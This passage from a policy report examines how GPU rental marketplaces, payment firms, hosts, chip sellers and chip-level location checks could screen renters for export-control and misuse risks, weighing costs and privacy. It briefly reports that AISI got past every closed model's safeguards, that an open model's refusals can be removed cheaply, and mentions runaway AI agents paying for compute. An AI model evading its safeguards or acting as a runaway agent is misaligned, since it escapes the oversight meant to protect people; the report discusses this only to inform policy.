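A mainstream cloud would take the customer's details but would probably have no reason to report them. Sixteen B200s have 576,000 units of TPP, less than 5 percent of the amount that triggers the November export rule. The thresholds in Egan and Heim's proposal and the Commerce Department's draft on training runs were far higher. A customer with a real card and no criminal record could run K3 on a mainstream cloud without attracting attention. Someone planning a crime would have to let the cloud keep a record of their identity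 or use another person's.

Closed models are another alternative, and often a better one because they are more capable. Their developers monitor them, which slows misuse but does not rule it out. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Its experts needed ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

Stolen accounts get around identity checks. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described criminals who used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted AI models, and estimated that one victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. Microsoft sued a group that year for using its customers' stolen keys to generate harmful images. Because the victim gets the bill, a thief can ignore the price of GPUs, unlike someone renting on a marketplace.

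Because there are so many substitutes, refusing anonymous renters would mainly add some cost and leave better evidence. The effect would be greatest for large models and would shrink as smaller models improved.

### Where the effort should go

Earlier proposals for customer checks differed on whether to cover small customers. Commerce's 2024 draft included them because Commerce wanted to trace hackers, whereas Egan and Heim would have exempted them to concentrate on the few companies able to build the most advanced models.

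Much of the current dispute is about whether developers should release dangerous models at all. In The Next Web's article, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues against publishing them, and Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies that open models help defenders. The US government has left the choice to developers for now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it.

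Checks on renters may still help after a model is released, because nobody can recall it and the computing needed to run it is one of the few things that governments can then influence. This is a decent argument for K3, which needs hardware that few people own, but it fails for a model that runs on a gaming card.

Others would focus on defense. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users, so organizations have to prepare for attacks, and he agrees.

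AISI also wants organizations to prepare, but it values delay more. It calls the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix weaknesses. From its own measurements, AISI estimates that the buffer for hacking is four to seven months. Screening on marketplaces could lengthen it slightly for the largest models, though probably by less than the uncertainty in that estimate. Defenders can use the buffer only if they have the stronger closed models before attackers get the open ones, and many small organizations, such as a local hospital with one IT employee, will not have started fixing weaknesses by then.

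## Where checks could be added and what they would cost

Five parties have some control over a marketplace rental: the operator that opens the account, the company that moves the money, the host that owns the machine, the seller that supplied the host's chips, and the company that designed them. Each knows something different about the renter, so a rule that works for one may be useless or very expensive for another.

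### The sign-up page

The marketplace operator is the first to deal with a renter, and checking a person's identity is cheap. Stripe, which processes Vast.ai's card payments, also sells a service that compares an identity document with a selfie for about $1.50 per person. Checking all of Vast.ai's roughly 120,000 users would cost about $180,000. Honest renters would lose a few minutes and have to trust the company with a copy of their passport.

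Such a check would stop sanctioned people who use their own names and would hinder AI agents acting alone. It would not reveal that a Singaporean employee works for a company with a parent in Beijing. Finding that out takes an ownership review. In a survey of corporate banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software, more than half put the cost of reviewing one corporate customer at between $1,500 and $3,000.

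Until August 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a sign-up policy much like Vast.ai's. Customers could open an account with only an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoins a day. They could get around the limit by opening more accounts. Binance pleaded guilty to money-laundering and sanctions offenses in November 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. US prosecutors found that it had enabled at least $898 million of trades between American users and users in Iran. The case shows that people in embargoed countries will use a large service that asks for only an email address. It is weaker evidence that identity checks are needed, because Binance could have blocked many of these users with the IP addresses it already had.

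Finance also shows how expensive universal checks can become. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS by Heim and Egan (2023), cites an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion in 2022 on all their work against financial crime, including monitoring transactions. Ronald Pol, who studies money-laundering controls, estimated in 2020 that these controls deprive criminals of less than 0.1 percent of their proceeds worldwide, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Recovered money is a poor measure of controls that are also meant to deter crime, but nobody has a good measure of the deterrence.

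Checking only large customers is much cheaper. Heim and Egan proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would now cost about $139 million to rent. No ordinary marketplace customer uses nearly that much, so a marketplace would need a lower threshold, and its effect would depend on what the threshold counted.

A spending limit of $1,000 a month would let an unchecked renter run gpt-oss-120b nonstop on one workstation GPU, or Kimi K3 for less than 12 hours. The limit would not stop anyone from removing a model's refusals, which can cost less than $200. A limit of 64 H100s at a time would suit the export rule better, because 64 H100s have about a twelfth of the total processing performance (TPP) at which the rule applies, and few hobbyists need that many. Heim and Egan note that renting more than 512 AI chips usually already requires negotiating with the provider. On a marketplace, software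 might fill such an order without anyone speaking to the customer.

Above the limit, the operator could ask where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A company could lie, but the question would at least warn honest companies, and prosecutors could use a false answer against those that lied.

### Payment

Card networks already exclude some people whom marketplaces would accept. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, so cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad, and neither network serves Iranian banks. A marketplace that took only cards would turn away most residents of both countries, whether or not sanctions applied to them. It would hardly affect a Chinese company whose Singapore subsidiary has a corporate card. The subsidiary's bank may know who owns it, but the card statement shows only the merchant's name and the amount,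 not the number of GPUs.

An exchange that checks its customers knows who bought a token, but it may not know that the token was later spent on computing, especially if it passed through other wallets first. Marketplace operators and hosts can buy software that examines a wallet's past transactions for links to addresses on sanctions lists. This catches known wallets, but a new wallet has little history to examine.

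Wallet screening can also block the wrong people. After the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, someone used it to send small sums to celebrities and other well-known wallet owners. The website of Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, then blocked some of the recipients, who could not have refused the money.

Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze them in a customer's wallet. Circle, which issues one of the largest, froze its tokens at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses. The GENIUS Act, a US law from 2025, requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens. Freezing could cut off a runaway agent's money once investigators knew its wallet, but it would not affect a Chinese developer that is not on any government blacklist. Akash's ACT credits come from the network's own software, so there is no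 outside issuer that could be asked to freeze them.

### The host

Hosts control the machines but know the least about who is using them. If the law made each host identify its renters, someone renting from ten hosts would have to show a passport to ten strangers. Small hosts also couldn't afford the checks. A host who rented out an RTX 4090 for 35 cents an hour and found customers half the time would earn about $1,500 a year before paying for electricity, enough for one of the cheaper ownership reviews. Such a host would probably stop hosting or ignore the rule.

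It would make more sense for operators to do the checking and for hosts to accept only renters who have passed. Akash has no operator to do this, but it already lets auditors attach signed statements to hosts. The network could let verification companies attach similar statements to renters' wallets, confirming that the owner has passed a check without publishing a name. Hosts' bidding software could then ignore orders from wallets without one. American hosts would have a reason to use this filter, since they are liable for sanctions violations even if they don't know who the renter is.

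Hosts who voluntarily checked their customers would lose business to hosts who didn't. Aave tried a similar arrangement in 2022 with Aave Arc, a lending market open only to institutions that an approved company had vetted. It attracted far less money than Aave's open market.

Governments could also approve the hosts. In 2024 BIS set up a program that vets foreign data centers and then lets them receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. A marketplace could similarly offer large clusters only from data centers that agree to check their customers. There would be few enough of these data centers to inspect, since few of Vast.ai's hosts have its certified label. The requirement would apply to the few hosts with enough connected GPUs for serious training, but not to gaming PCs. Smaller data centers that could not afford the audits would lose their best customers.

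### The chip seller

A host that wants more chips has to meet the sellers' conditions. Nvidia had already refused to supply cloud companies that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. The sellers' reported condition is stricter, allowing no Chinese renters at all, but CNBC's account of it, which Stan relays, relies on two unnamed people. Reports differ on what Nvidia's limit measures. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a share of revenue, a limit a cloud company could meet by charging its other customers more.

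According to Faisal, the customer lists that Nvidia now requires from neoclouds must also show how much capacity each customer needs. Nvidia can take back chips if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia has not published these requirements, so neither customers nor regulators can see how it applies them.

Contract terms can restrict more than the law does and take effect sooner. Under the November rule, a data center can supply covered companies with up to 12,000,000 TPP without a license and apply for a license to supply more, but a seller's total ban allows neither. A Chinese hospital that wants ten GPUs in Thailand for a week could lose access to them and have no agency to appeal to. Even a neocloud with a BIS license could lose its supply of chips if it used the license.

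Marketplaces weaken this control because a neocloud can list its idle GPUs on one. Its customer list might then include only the marketplace, not the actual renters. Nvidia could close this gap by requiring neoclouds to use only marketplaces that identify large customers. That might change marketplace policies faster than a new law would, since Vast.ai recruits neoclouds as hosts. Nvidia would have little influence over hosts who own older or second-hand chips and don't plan to buy more.

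### The chip itself

Timing a chip's replies can help to prove where it is. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with an authenticated identity. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fiber, and a reply within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip is not in Shenzhen.

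A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that such checks would produce leads for inspectors and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also warns that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the cost of a software-only system below $1 million for setup and several years of operation. CSET favors a central system run by a trusted third party, with physical inspections to follow up leads, which would presumably cost more.

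The main obstacle now seems to be agreement on the rules. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, points to working prototypes on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill that contains them, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

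That bill, the Chip Security Act, may soon become law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two other chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. According to Faisal, Nvidia has already told foreign neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence, its program for monitoring processors, whose records could support US government audits.

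The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips shipped abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, notes that Commerce could choose periodic audits instead of signals from the chip, and that the bill does not require surprise inspections. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. The requirement applies to chips that are exported or transferred, so it would probably miss those that hosts already have and don't move. The 2025 draft also excluded consumer hardware (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), which would leave out many small hosts' gaming cards.

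Location checks do little about remote renters, because the chips they rent are in their declared locations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The checks would help find hosts with smuggled chips, such as the H100s that SemiAnalysis found for sale on Chinese marketplaces.

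Other measures would limit what a chip can do, whoever uses it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for the ability to pause AI development. It lists several such measures, including caps on a chip's total operations, licenses that the owner must keep renewing, and fixed sets, in which a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a preset group of other chips.

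If that group were a rack of 72 GPUs, a renter could still run Kimi K3, but a training run on 800 GPUs would have to use slower links between racks. The limit would work without identifying the renter. It would also slow every honest developer of large models unless the government approved larger groups for them. It could not be applied to chips already in use, and methods for training over the internet would weaken it. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that many hardware measures are not ready. Foster plans a bill next year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to verify its license before it could connect. Such a license would identify the host rather than the renter.

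| Point of control | What it can reveal | Whom it would mostly stop | Main weakness | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check for all renters | A person's name and nationality | Listed individuals, agents acting alone | Does not reveal a parent company | A few minutes and a copy of a passport |
| Ownership check above 64 GPUs | Headquarters and owners | Restricted developers | Renters can split orders | Paperwork for larger companies |
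| Cards only | The cardholder's bank and country | Residents of Russia and Iran | Foreign subsidiaries have cards | Loss of cryptocurrency as an option |
| Wallet screening | Links to listed addresses | Known sanctioned wallets | New wallets have no history | Wrongly blocked wallets |
| Duties on each host | Whatever the renter shows | Few, if small hosts ignore the rule | Too many hosts to supervise | Copies of documents with many strangers |
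| Chip sellers' terms | Customer lists | Chinese customers of neoclouds | No hold over hosts who need no chips | Refusal of small, lawful Chinese customers |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Smugglers | Silent about remote renters | Little |
| Limits on linking chips | Nothing about the renter | Developers of large models | Only new chips | Slower training without approval |

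### One renter, many accounts

Renters could try to avoid any threshold by splitting their orders across accounts. If checks applied from 64 GPUs, a company that wanted 800 could open 13 accounts with no more than 63 GPUs each. If they applied from eight, it would need 115 accounts, which is more trouble and easier to notice. A lower threshold would therefore make evasion harder but require checks on many more harmless customers.

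An operator can look for accounts that share a card, a wallet or an IP address, but it cannot see what the same customer rents from its competitors. Banks have long had the same problem, and American law addresses it with rules that have no equivalent for compute sellers. Banks report large cash transactions to a single agency, the law protects them from lawsuits when they share suspicions of money laundering with one another, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime.

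Sellers would need to describe customers and GPUs in the same way for shared information to be useful. Each report would need the customer's verified identity and parent company, the type and number of chips, the dates, and the data center, because the export rule adds up computing by data center. Heim and Egan suggest that sellers report to the government every six months how much computing customers in each region are renting. Sending the data only to the government could ease antitrust concerns, since competitors would not see each other's sales. Six-monthly totals would show trends, but DeepSeek V3's final training run took about two months, so a similar run could finish before anyone saw the figures.

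For customers near the threshold, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists share without revealing the others. In a common version, both sellers use the same public function H to turn each customer's identifier x into a number. One seller raises the result to a secret power a and the other to a secret power b, using a type of arithmetic that makes the powers infeasible to work out. They exchange lists, and each applies its own power to the other's entries. A customer on both lists ends up with the same number, H(x)^(ab), on each. The sellers can then add up that customer's GPUs without seeing each other's remaining customers.

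The method fails if the customer gives each seller a different identifier. Email addresses and wallets are easy to change, so matching them would catch only careless renters. A passport number or company registration number would work much better, but sellers would have to collect it even from customers below the threshold, because otherwise nobody could tell when ten small customers were the same company. Regulators therefore have to choose between checking small customers' identities and accepting that some large customers will pass as small ones. A light identity check on everyone, with ownership reviews only for large totals, would be a reasonable compromise if governments decided that finding these customers mattered enough.

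### What honest users would lose

Identity records attract thieves. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy data on about 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. Coinbase estimated the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million. A small GPU marketplace would probably protect such documents less well than Coinbase did. Operators could reduce the risk by having a specialist firm check the documents and keeping only the result, though investigators would then have to ask that firm for a customer's name.

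Anonymity also protects people who have done nothing wrong, such as a journalist using a private model to study leaked files. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech, for example by striking down an Ohio ban on unsigned campaign leaflets in 1995. A renter could argue that an identity check burdens the right to write and publish with a computer. A rule for all customers of a commercial service would be easier to defend, particularly if it exempted small rentals. Location checks on chips raise fewer privacy problems. A supporter quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the location signals reveal nothing about how a customer is using the chip.

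Students and researchers in sanctioned countries have more to lose, because many operators will block all of Iran. Treasury could issue a general license for small academic rentals, and identity checks could then help operators distinguish students from military laboratories. But operators would earn little from these customers, so most would probably keep the block. Even GitHub, which had many Iranian users and the resources of its owner Microsoft, took about a year and a half to restore full service in Iran.

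### Where renters would go and who would enforce the rules

Stricter rules for companies could drive renters to protocols that no company runs. ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, began requiring identity documents in 2018, but dropped the requirement in January 2021 and started routing trades through decentralized exchanges. A GPU marketplace could similarly stop managing accounts and let renters and hosts deal with each other through a blockchain.

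Moving computing is harder than moving tokens, because somebody has to own the GPUs. Akash, with its hundreds of GPUs, could have taken on many people who needed one or eight, but not a customer that needed thousands. Higher demand would also attract more hosts. The objection that customers would move elsewhere is therefore stronger against checks on small renters than against checks on large ones.

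Renters could also move to other countries' clouds. Heim and Egan warn that American companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners to escape a rule that only the United States had adopted. Heim and colleagues think a scheme would need several countries to take part. The November rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to American chips wherever they are.

Even a well-designed rule needs people to enforce it. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald reported in 2023 for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have more officers there now, but they also have larger cases than the marketplaces to pursue. Epoch AI describes an indictment that accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, which went on to China. At the H100's launch price, that sum would buy about 73,000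 H100s, more than the generous estimate of 50,000 for all the marketplaces together. Epoch AI also cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, which appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported.

An inspector who finds one such gap can account for more computing than all the marketplaces offer. Identity checks would not take that inspector's time if operators ran and paid for them, but reports to the government would. The police agency Europol found in 2017 that investigators in the European Union followed up only about 10 percent of the suspicious transactions that banks and other companies reported. Operators could instead keep their records, hand them over on request, and report only customers whose known rentals approached the export threshold.
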